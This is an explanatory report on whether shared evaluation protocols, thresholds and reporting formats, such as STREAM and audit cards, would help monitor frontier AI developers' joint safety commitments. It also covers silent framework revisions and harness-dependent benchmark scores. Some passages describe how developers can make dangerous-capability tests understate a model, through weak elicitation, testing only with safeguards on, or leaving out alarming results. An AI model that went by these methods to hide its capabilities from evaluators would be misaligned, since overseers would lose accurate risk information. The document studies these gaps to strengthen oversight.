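# Common evaluation protocols and reporting formats for frontier AI, and whether they make joint safety commitments easier to monitor

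## What have frontier developers promised in common, and what could be standardised?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2024 they have made several joint commitments, which are safety promises made in the same or similar terms, sometimes by signing a single text. The main ones are voluntary, so their force depends largely on somebody noticing when a company breaks one.

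It is hard to tell whether frontier developers are keeping their joint safety commitments, because each tests its models and reports the results in its own way. Whether common tests, risk thresholds and report formats would solve this depends on exactly what the companies promised, and some promises are much easier to check than others.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)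 records the addition of more companies in February 2025.

AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories must assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which safeguards or a halt become necessary, and explain how they chose them. They must say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold. They must publish all this in a policy called a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

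The wording leaves much to each signatory's discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may define them by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Companies don't have to be transparent where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They may also change their approach over time if they publish the change and their reasons. However, the signatories also agree that it should be possible to assess whether someone has crossed a threshold.

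### The White House accord of September 2026

The newer text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is shorter and narrower. President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories wrote only that turning its steps into law might make sense over time.

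The accord fits on one page, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. The four layers include no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing methodology; the companies agreed instead to meet regularly and work out standards.

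Deadlines followed on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the signatories are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. On a literal reading, a company that tries to meet the deadline for board review but misses it has not broken its commitment. The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each.

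### Three kinds of promise

These texts, and individual companies' related statements, contain three kinds of promise: to follow a process, to act when a threshold is reached, and to slow down if others do.

A process promise is a commitment to take a particular step, such as running a test, publishing a document or letting an outsider in. The accord's auditor deadline is one example. It would be breached if no auditor had been hired by 31 December, and the evidence would be an engagement letter or its absence. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is another. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. That makes twelve companies, but sixteen originally signed, so at least four seem not to have kept the promise, unless they published something that they would call a framework and GovAI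 would not. Checking the promise therefore requires an agreed definition of a framework, even though the answer is only yes or no.

Developers can also fail to keep promises about process without the public knowing. At the Bletchley summit of 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access. The institute would have known this first-hand, but outsiders had to rely on press reports to find out.

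A threshold promise commits a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back once the model reaches a stated level. At Seoul, for example, developers promised not to deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold. A developer would breach this promise by releasing a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards. To show a breach, a monitor needs the threshold as it stood before the test, a sufficiently reliable test result, a description of the safeguards with some evidence that they work, and the release date. However, signatories undertake to continue only if *they assess* that the remaining risk is below the threshold. A developer that tests carelessly and honestly concludes that its model is safe may have broken the duty to assess risk properly, but it is not clear that it has broken the promise to stop.

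In June 2026, Anthropic came close to making a conditional promise, an undertaking to slow down if others verifiably do so. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to develop their successors, it wrote, as quoted by Lawfare, that "we expect that we would" slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is one company's expectation, so it is at most half of a joint commitment. Anthropic would breach it only if the others had slowed down, Anthropic could tell that they had, and it carried on regardless. Evidence of a breach would have to cover training activity inside several companies at once. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a meaningful pause would take several well-resourced labs in several countries,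 each able to verify that the others had stopped. Such a promise cannot be kept or broken until someone builds the means to verify a pause.

A promise can also move from one kind towards another. Anthropic's policy once set a threshold at which it would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. The company dropped that in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's reason, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It is unclear whether this breached what Anthropic had agreed to in Seoul. The Seoul text allows changes of approach if the company explains them, as Anthropic did, but it is hard to tell from the wording alone whether that clause covers the promise not to deploy. People also disagreed about what the old policy had meant, which testing could not have resolved.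 GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewriting concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding, unilateral promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

### From wording to a finding

Judging whether a developer has kept a promise takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong. Anthropic's best-known threshold case illustrates these steps.

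The wording is the Seoul promise to set thresholds and act on them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave this content. Its first version defined levels of capability and, for each, the safeguards that the company would need; Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. (The policy keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, is version 3.4.)

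The next step is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For a threshold on biological weapons, it might consist of laboratory problems that experts know are hard for beginners. Besides the model itself, the score depends on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test) and on elicitation (the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance). If testers put little effort into elicitation, the model will get a low score and appear to be below the threshold.

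Someone must then judge whether the result means the model is dangerous, since a score alone cannot settle that. In this case, Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It also compares other companies' filters against bioweapons requests to its ASL-3 defences.

Developers normally publish their tests and results with a new model in a model report, often called a system card or model card. An outsider can compare this report with the company's framework to check whether the company tested for what it said it would and introduced safeguards when the framework required them. If it did, then it complied by its own account. Outsiders so far have only Anthropic's word that its safeguards went live and work as described. Verification, which means establishing that a reported claim is true, requires more than reading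 reports side by side.

### What could become common

Four things along that path could be the same for every developer.

Definitions and thresholds are one thing that could be standardised. At the close of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' commitments leave each signatory to set its own thresholds, and a single threshold may not suit companies whose systems and releases differ.

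Another candidate for standardisation is the evaluation protocol, the full set of rules for a test's tasks, prompts, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring. Neither the Seoul text nor the accord contains one.

Developers could also standardise the reporting format, a fixed list of what they must state about a test and its result, and in what form. The Seoul signatories promised "public transparency" but did not specify its form. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes something close to a format for the period before training starts. Its list includes the expected dates of the training run, the computing power it will use, a description of the data, the capability the company expects and whether that approaches a threshold, and which outside testers the company has engaged and for how many weeks. One advantage is that readers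 can check some items against others. Computing power, data and training time together give a rough forecast of capability, so readers would have reason to question a company that reports a very large run but predicts a weak model. After release, they can also check whether the testers got the weeks they had been promised.

The last category is rules of access, which set what a checker may look at and when. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

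Progress on one of these can leave the others unchanged. If the six accord companies adopted a single definition of dangerous cyber capability, their scores would still not be comparable if one company gave its model a single attempt at each task and another gave fifty. If they also adopted a common protocol, a company could still publish its average and leave out the worst result. If they then added a common format, readers would still have little means of telling whether any of the six reports was true. An evaluator with on-site access, however, could establish a great deal about one company without any common measure.

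### Who is watching, and what they can see

Cross-developer monitoring means checking whether several developers are complying with a joint commitment. Four kinds of monitor might do this, and they have access to different information.

| Monitor | Can see | Mostly cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public, including journalists and academics | Safety frameworks, model reports, the behaviour of released models | Unreleased models, and whatever a company withholds as risky or commercially sensitive |
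| Rival developers | The same, with the expertise to recognise an odd result | Each other's internal tests and training plans |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer's terms allow, possibly including unreleased models and internal practice | Developers that have not let them in |
| Governments | Confidential detail, where a company shares it or a law requires it | Much of what companies based abroad share only with their own governments |

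Under the Seoul text, a signatory that keeps something from the public should share it with "trusted actors", including its home government. In Belfield's example, a company could tell the public that its protection of a training run is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of five graded security levels it actually operates at. This works well when one government monitors its own companies, but the Seoul signatories have their headquarters in North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, so they have no single home government. Rival companies understand the tests best, but exchanging sensitive information privately with competitors raises competition-law concerns. Belfield thinks publishing the information, or disclosing it to governments, would avoid those concerns.

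### Comparing developers, and checking one

A monitor may want to know whether a developer has met a fixed requirement, or how developers compare on their models' capacity for harm, the thoroughness of their testing, or the precautions they took with equally dangerous models. For the auditor deadline of 31 December, a monitor only needs to check each of the six companies separately, and it doesn't matter if they all hire different auditors with different methods. A threshold that a company set for itself can also be checked separately, and the best test may be one built around that company's system. The same is true of a mutual promise to halt, which a monitor can check one company at a time. But if companies promise to slow down by as much as the others, or to stop "under the same conditions", as Anthropic put it, somebody has to measure all of them on one scale.

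Common measures do not work equally well for comparing developers and for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. In an invented example, the true capability of developer A's model is 70, that of developer B's is 60, and the threshold is 65. If a common test leaves out a tool that both models would have in real use, and both scores drop by 10, they become 60 and 50. This is a shared error, a fault in the common protocol that shifts every developer's score in the same direction. A still ranks above B, but its model now appears to be under a threshold that it has crossed. If the test instead suits B's system better, and only A loses points, 15 of them, the scores are 55 and 60. This is fit error, the part of a score that arises because a common protocol suits one system better than another. It reverses the ranking and also hides that A's model has crossed the threshold. A test designed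 for A's system alone might have avoided this error, but its score could not be compared with B's.

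## How comparable are developers' safety reports today, and what does a common format add?

A monitor who sees a gap between two developers' scores has to know how each company ran its test before reading anything into it, and the public record seldom contains enough to find out. The broadest measurement of that record comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, who merged test results from public leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers' contributions into one database. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.)

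### What published results leave out

Those results make up 50,461 entries, each for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues checked every entry for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, they looked for the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits. They found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one item, and no agentic entry included the plan or the limits. A monitor therefore can't repeat most of these tests from the public record, and can't rule out that two developers' scores differ only because they used different settings.

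On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and someone else had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may come from how the database was compiled, since a score copied from a leaderboard can lack settings that the original document gave in a footnote. But a monitor who reads the leaderboard would not see those settings either.

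On public benchmarks, a monitor is more likely to lack a replication than an independent result. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so a monitor usually has no second figure to compare with the first. But that party is often not the developer. Third parties had reported 186 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the developer was rarely the only source on safety benchmarks (0.8%, compared with 15.1% on agentic benchmarks).

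Organisations that scored the same model on the same benchmark by the same rule often reported different results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of such scores, each from two or more organisations, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. If one model's score can vary by 14 points depending on who tests it, a monitor who ranks two developers on a five-point gap may be relying on a difference in how the tests were set up.

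The 51.9% figure rests on only 181 groups, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance variation between runs. Only 7.2% of all combinations with more than one reporter showed a divergence, probably because the organisations in most of them had no comparable scores. Matching names across sources also sometimes produces errors. In the database, one organisation gives Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on a general knowledge test and another gives it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, and the wide gap suggests that the two organisations tested different models in the family.

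The database also consists largely of general benchmarks, judging by its sources and the tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge that Reuel and colleagues use as examples. Joint safety commitments depend on other questions, such as whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. Companies often test for this in-house with private questions, and the results rarely appear on a leaderboard. So the percentages don't measure safety reporting. They do show that secrecy doesn't fully explain thin reporting, because reports also omit harmless details, such as the temperature used in a maths test.

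### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests closer to the commitments. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the purpose of a test to the conclusion the developer drew from it.

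The developer must explain which threat the test bears on (what kind of attacker, which route to harm, which capability) and what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and must include a sample question with an answer. It must then give the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how people or another model graded the answers. A third group of criteria covers the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and elicitation. The developer must then report the scores, with a margin of error and the number of runs, and either report how human experts performed on the same test or explain why it left this out. Finally, it must state what evidence would have overturned its conclusion, how performance might improve in the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether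 anyone disagreed with the interpretation of them.

A reviewer gives each criterion a full point, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, or nothing. For elicitation, the developer earns half a point by listing how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether they gave it tools or supporting software. For a full point, the developer must describe all this in detail, including the limits on computing and the sampling settings. Only information in the model report itself counts. A developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper, for example, because the aim is to give readers all the evidence in one place. Some criteria don't apply to every test, so a report on a multiple-choice test doesn't need to explain how written answers were graded.

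Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently scored the reporting on most tests. All three then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one developer for at least one test, and eight of those were met in full. No developer met the other seven. No report included a sample question, fully described elicitation or stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusion.

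Reporting on any single test was much thinner than the best practice found across the three companies. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one laboratory-protocol test, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different information. On a virology test that all three used in some version, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A monitor checking whether each model beat the experts by more than chance would have found some of the necessary information missing from every company's report.

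All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows how far existing practice was from the standard, but not what happens when a developer tries to follow it. The sample is also favourable, because Reed and colleagues chose reports with enough detail to score. They note that some other companies had published no model report for their flagship models, or too little to compare. The scorers also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

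### Who tested, and on what terms

STREAM mainly covers the evaluation itself, but readers also need to know about the evaluator, particularly now that each signatory of the White House accord must hire an external auditor or evaluator of its own choosing. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a form for this in *Audit Cards*. It covers the evaluation's scope and method, the evaluators' expertise and background, their access and resources, how the developer selected and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Evaluators must also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

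The access entry is there because an evaluator's findings can depend on the terms of access. If a company gives outsiders three days with a model whose safeguards are on, and they find nothing dangerous, they have learned much less than if they had found nothing in three weeks with a version without safeguards. The two findings would look the same if they were published without those terms. The entry on selection and payment matters because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a motive to be lenient.

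Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. Each item scored 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated and 1.15 for describing how, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, mostly about the people recruited to provide human comparison scores rather than the evaluators. Scores also varied within companies, and the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

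Governance documents at the time gave evaluators little reason to report what access they had. Only two of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies required or recommended it, and neither was among the six company policies in the sample. These figures predate the accord, but if the six companies' auditors report in the same way, the public will learn that each company has an auditor and very little about what that auditor could examine.

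### The promises themselves, and how they change

A monitor checks a model report against the developer's safety framework, so the frameworks also need to be comparable, or at least specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company decides and checks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

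These percentages measure companies against an ideal they never promised to meet, so a score of 18% is not evidence of a breach. The reasons for the low scores are more useful to a monitor. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also often qualify significant steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider". Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Even a perfect model report wouldn't help with this, because the monitor would have nothing definite to compare it with.

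They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. The model reports showed the same pattern. Much of the missing material already exists somewhere in the industry, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to provide it.

Developers also revise their frameworks, as the Seoul text allows. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this change the companies' own explanations disclosed. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs, announcements and marked-up texts, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.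 For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Four of the twelve pairs were xAI's, and xAI had published no account at all. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies left 118 of them out of their accounts entirely. For another 134 they named the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. This gives two rates of silence:

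- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%
- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

Both rates depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by reference to progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version refers only to "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its capability levels as sharpened. Zhu does not infer any intent to conceal from this, and people who write changelogs may simply be more inclined to mention what they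 have added.

The coding is the weak point, because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Their codes agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it. In a sample of fifty commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under two further models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but recoding seems unlikely to bring it anywhere near zero.

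Across the eight pairs, longer accounts tended to leave only slightly less unsaid (a rank correlation of −0.24 with the strict rate). The correlation was stronger for accounts with more separate items (−0.58), though eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate of either. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it omitted or only hinted at two of them. Anthropic published no redline for the larger revision before that, in February 2026, which removed its commitment to pause. The company's account of that revision fully identified 28 of the 86 material changes.

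### What a fixed list changes

The first benefit of a common format is that it makes omissions visible. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included a chart comparing it with earlier Gemini models on chemical and biological tests. No human scores appeared, which a reader could easily have missed. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. If a common form had a line for expert performance, the developer would have to fill it in, explain why it can't, or leave a blank that even readers who don't know the field would notice.

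Fixed fields also let software compare reports. Reuel and colleagues had to build software that recognises the different names sources use, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and that traces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to its subset, source and scoring rule. Zhu had to code 710 commitments because almost no company had listed its changes one by one. If developers used the same field names every time, a monitor could automatically flag a company that stopped reporting its number of runs or switched to a different version of a test between models. This matters most for promises that last for years, because a reader who sees only the latest document can't tell that something has been removed.

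Developers can also choose flattering results. In a test of dangerous capability, that means a low score, which a developer can get in several ways without lying. It can test only the model with its safeguards on, put little work into elicitation, report the average when the best run was alarming, or decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. A developer following STREAM can still do all of these things, but readers would be able to tell, because the developer has to disclose the active safeguards and the elicitation methods, justify its choice of summary figure, give results under other conditions or state that it tried none, and state whether it set its danger threshold before the test.

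However, STREAM limits cherry-picking only within each test, because it covers only the evaluations that appear in a model report. A developer that runs six tests and publishes the five reassuring ones can still get full marks for its reporting on each of the five. Preventing this requires a list of mandatory tests, or at least a declaration of every test the developer ran, and a common format doesn't necessarily include either.

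Results on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols, show why it helps to report which version of a test was used. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the model a score of 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice version with a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a recommended version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and tested both models on it. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, where better models no longer score higher.

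| Item on the list | What a monitor could conclude with the item blank | What a monitor could conclude with it filled in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer format, and what it does to the difficulty | o3 is no better than o1 at this task | The equal scores may come from an easy format |
| Results under other test conditions | Nothing that would settle that doubt | o3 is better than o1, by 44% to 35% |
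| Number of runs and margin of error | Nothing about whether nine points could be chance | Whether the improvement is larger than the noise |
| Score that would rule the capability in or out, fixed in advance | That o3 has improved, but not whether this matters | Whether o3 passed the level that OpenAI had set |
| Elicitation methods | That the model can do at least this well | Roughly how much better it might do with more effort |

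The first two rows show what happened, in effect, when SecureBio published its results. The other three show what OpenAI could have added. A monitor checking a threshold promise had no reason, from the original figures in this test, to think that o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1, but the later figures gave a reason to ask whether it did.

The form alone wouldn't have produced the 44%, because somebody had to run the harder version. OpenAI also couldn't have declared a departure from a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published. But OpenAI could have entered "no other conditions tested", and a careful reader would then have known not to take the two equal scores as evidence that nothing had changed. Somebody would still have to verify the numbers even if every line were filled in.

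### Objections to a common format

The most common worry about any reporting form is that companies will learn to fill it with boilerplate that commits them to nothing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. A developer can answer "how did you develop the test?" at length without saying anything informative, but that is harder when the question is whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. There is no direct evidence yet that this works on model reports, but the framework revisions offer some indirect support. Companies' general descriptions of what had changed left most of it unclear, and the accounts with more separate items were somewhat clearer. If that holds more widely, a format should ask for many small facts and few explanations.

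Readers can also mistake a complete report for evidence that a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues call this risk safetywashing and admit that they can't fully prevent it. In their data, the documentation for MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, fills 26 of the 28 fields in their scheme, yet 98% of the results that people report on it lack the settings needed to repeat them. Neither figure measures how a model behaves. Reuel and colleagues therefore show gaps and refuse to award grades or passes. STREAM produces a score, which is easier to misuse. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the STREAM standard while its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe, but people who rank companies by their scores are likely to forget this.

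Some details are dangerous to publish, and others are commercially valuable. A sample question about a pathogen could teach a reader something harmful, and a full account of elicitation could show attackers how to get past safeguards. Under STREAM, a developer may black out sensitive parts of a question. It can also withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers would publish their evidence where that is safe and show it to confidential reviewers where it isn't. Those who can do neither could still describe their work, but could no longer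 use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

That last rule would suit joint commitments well because it would discourage secrecy. At present, a developer can withhold its evidence and still announce that its model is below the threshold. Under the rule, it would have to admit that it can't show this to anyone. The weak point is the outside body's statement, whose reliability depends on that body's access and independence, so the statement needs something like an audit card.

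The remaining objection to a common format is the time and expense of reporting. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes time from busy evaluators, and that the burden would be heaviest for small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. They supply a three-page template and suggest that an outside evaluator fill in the parts it knows best. A smaller developer whose models are well behind the frontier may also compare its model with a stronger one instead of paying for a trial with human experts. The objection is weak for a frontier developer, which has already run the test and knows its own settings. It is stronger for a small evaluation firm working to a release date, or for a small developer that would have to run new tests to have anything to report. Monitors would lose little if these smaller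 organisations used a shorter form, because the joint commitments concern the most capable models.

### Different tests stay different

A common reporting format doesn't make results from different tests comparable. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reported scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used an early variant, with a slightly different set of questions and one correct answer to each. Anthropic had used the harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. If all three had completed every item in STREAM, a monitor would know exactly why Claude's score can't be compared with o3's and could avoid a false ranking. The monitor still couldn't tell which model gives better help with a virology experiment. Somebody would have to test all three models on the same questions under the same rules to find out.

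## Does the same test measure different systems equally well?

Even if all three models answered the same questions under the same rules, the rules might suit one model better than the others. Developers train their models to work with particular arrangements of memory, tools and thinking time, which differ between companies. Identical conditions can therefore produce fit error, which looks just like a gap in ability.

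### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest public example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to safety commitments. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them.

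In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer designed. In Astra's case it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

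| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two published headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness, so they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is still almost 36 points.

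Astra scored 62.7% with the same plain interface as other companies' models, so readers can use that score to compare them. It scored 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, so it doesn't treat the lower score as a mistake.

OpenAI had already described how the harness can lower a model's score, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest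 messages. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations, as it trains its models to do, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize then tested Astra with both kinds of harness and found a large gap in the same direction.

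Suppose that ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and that the developers had agreed on a threshold of 80%. Astra would score well below it with one harness and far above it with the other, although the model and the games were the same. Using different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

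### How differences between systems move a score

Whether a test allows tools can affect how fairly it compares models. In 2025 OpenAI gave its own and Anthropic's models factual questions with web browsing switched off. OpenAI (2025) notes that all of them score extremely well on such questions when they can browse, and suggests that models optimised with browsing in mind struggle without it. If so, a protocol that forbids tools lowers the scores of models trained to look things up more than those of models trained to answer from memory. In a test of dangerous capability, the lower scores would make those models look safer than they are.

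In the Standard column above, changing only the reasoning effort moves Astra's score between 17.5% and 62.7%. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. Chance may explain some of that, because ARC Prize scores a single run rather than averaging several. In the Provider Adapter column, effort hardly changes the scores, though they are so close to 100% that there is little room for improvement.

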